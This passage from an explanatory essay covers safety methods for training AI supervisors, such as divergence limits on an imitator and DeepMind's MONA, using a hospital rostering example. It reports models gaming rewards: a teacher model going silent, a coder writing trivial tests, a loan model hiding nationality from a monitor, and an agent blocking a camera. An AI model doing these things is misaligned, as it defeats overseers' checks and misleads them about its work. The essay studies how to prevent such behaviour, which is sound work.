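Suppose hospital planners never sign a contract without approval. A cautious imitator trained on 1,000 of their decisions might still give signing without approval a probability of one in 1,000. A supervisor that signs unapproved contracts at that rate incurs no penalty for diverging from the imitator, and one that does so every time incurs a penalty of log(1,000), or 6.9 nats. The divergence from the planners themselves would be infinite in both cases.

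The formal result concerns an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. One program imitates people until some event happens for the first time, then maximizes the reward. No past data can count against it, because until that event it behaves exactly as people do. If this program is 20 bits longer than one that only imitates, it gets about a millionth as much weight. The supervisor can therefore switch to maximizing for a one-time penalty of roughly 20 bits, however long it then runs. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

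Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens (word pieces).

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment-scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5 out of 1. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its nats at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a while, the base model itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same strategy with moderate success. Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time,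 and to the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

A divergence limit of 10 nats lets a behavior become about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The experiment used a crude reward and a model that is weak by current standards, and it didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing strategies are especially simple. But it showed that a supervisor could use all its permitted divergence on one early change and then follow the new pattern with almost no further divergence. Developers should therefore limit divergence over a whole job instead of per word or per decision.

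To fix this, they propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the planners and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If three models give roster A probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, and roster B 30%, 40% and 50%, the imitator gives A 50% and B 30%. The remaining 20% is the probability that it asks a person for help. If the set includes the true model of the planners, the imitator gives zero probability to anything they would never do, and a supervisor that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to be at least as close to the planners.

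The chance of asking for help falls toward zero over time. However, nobody knew how to run the method at a practical scale, and Cohen and colleagues reported no experiments on it. They also expected it to allow at most "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance."

### Rewarding one step at a time

Another approach changes what the supervisor gets credit for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method from Google DeepMind called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows:

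rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ is how much the next step counts. MONA replaces all the later rewards with aᵢ, an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

rᵢ + aᵢ

In the hospital, a head nurse would read the supervisor's request to the solver and score it before the solver ran. The resulting roster's wage bill would not change the score. The supervisor could still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the head nurse. Asking the solver to count on-call nights as rest would earn a reward only if she approved of the request itself.

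Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods:

- *Writing tests and code.* A Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the code was better.
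- *Loan applications.* The model rewrote an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an identical Welsh applicant's. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never objected. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
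- *A blocked camera.* In a simple grid world, an agent earned one point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

These settings are small and artificial, and two of them have only two steps. But they test whether an early decision can set up a later reward that nobody intended, which is the relevant risk for a supervisor. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast in the camera setting and began testing approval from a learned model instead of a fixed formula.

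The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the model again learned to signal nationality. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and scores each step accordingly is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. A head nurse could drift toward this unintentionally if she sees the wage bill every month and comes to favor the wordings that preceded cheap rosters. The results would then reach the supervisor through her, though more slowly.

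MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The supervisor still has an incentive to make its requests look good to the head nurse. MONA doesn't address the selection inside the solver either, so the hospital would still need the limits and checks described earlier.

### Whether a supervisor can compete without outcome training

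A supervisor trained only by imitation stays near the level of the people it copies, but training on an overseer's approval can take it further. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each possible action, an ideal MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the overseer instead perfectly predicts the best possible continuation, the agent matches the best policy. Real overseers fail to recognize some good ideas as well as some bad ones. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and training on their approval would probably have taught the program not to play it.

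Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect MONA agents, almost by definition, to earn less measured reward than ordinary agents. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and preferred better monitoring while people could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

ToolOrchestra gives some idea of what a developer might lose without outcome training, which added 6.5 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and cut the average cost by two thirds. Su and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, as an orchestrator without this training. It came within 2.5 points of the trained model but cost almost six times as much. For a business that runs thousands of jobs a day, that difference would create commercial pressure to use the trained orchestrator. But Su and colleagues compared the trained model with models that only received instructions, and didn't test one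 that learned from approval. Training on approval might recover much of the saving, because an overseer can easily see that a simple question doesn't need an expensive model.

The results for JT-Safe-V2 are more encouraging. Feng and colleagues compared their router with one trained by supervised fine-tuning, using examples of the right choice. The supervised router averaged 62.7 at a cost of 8.67. Their own router averaged 43.3 at a cost of 6.31 on its automatic setting and 70.1 at a cost of 10.04 on its highest-performance setting, so the supervised router falls roughly on the line between those two points. Feng and colleagues expect the supervised router to do worse when there are many kinds of task. Its examples may also reflect which model scored best in the past. If so, its training would still depend on results, but only for choosing a model, not for wording requests.

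Both comparisons use tasks with clear answers, where outcome training has the greatest advantage. In MONA's coding experiment, where the score was incomplete, ordinary training produced a higher measured score but lower real quality. An approval-trained hospital supervisor might likewise run better wards but look worse in the accounts. The hospital could keep outcome training for narrow solvers whose scores are nearly complete. Giving it up for the supervisor would then reduce performance only on decisions such as which solver to call and what to ask for. A head nurse can judge most of those decisions in advance, and a brilliant request that no one can explain is worth much less there than a move of that kind is in Go.
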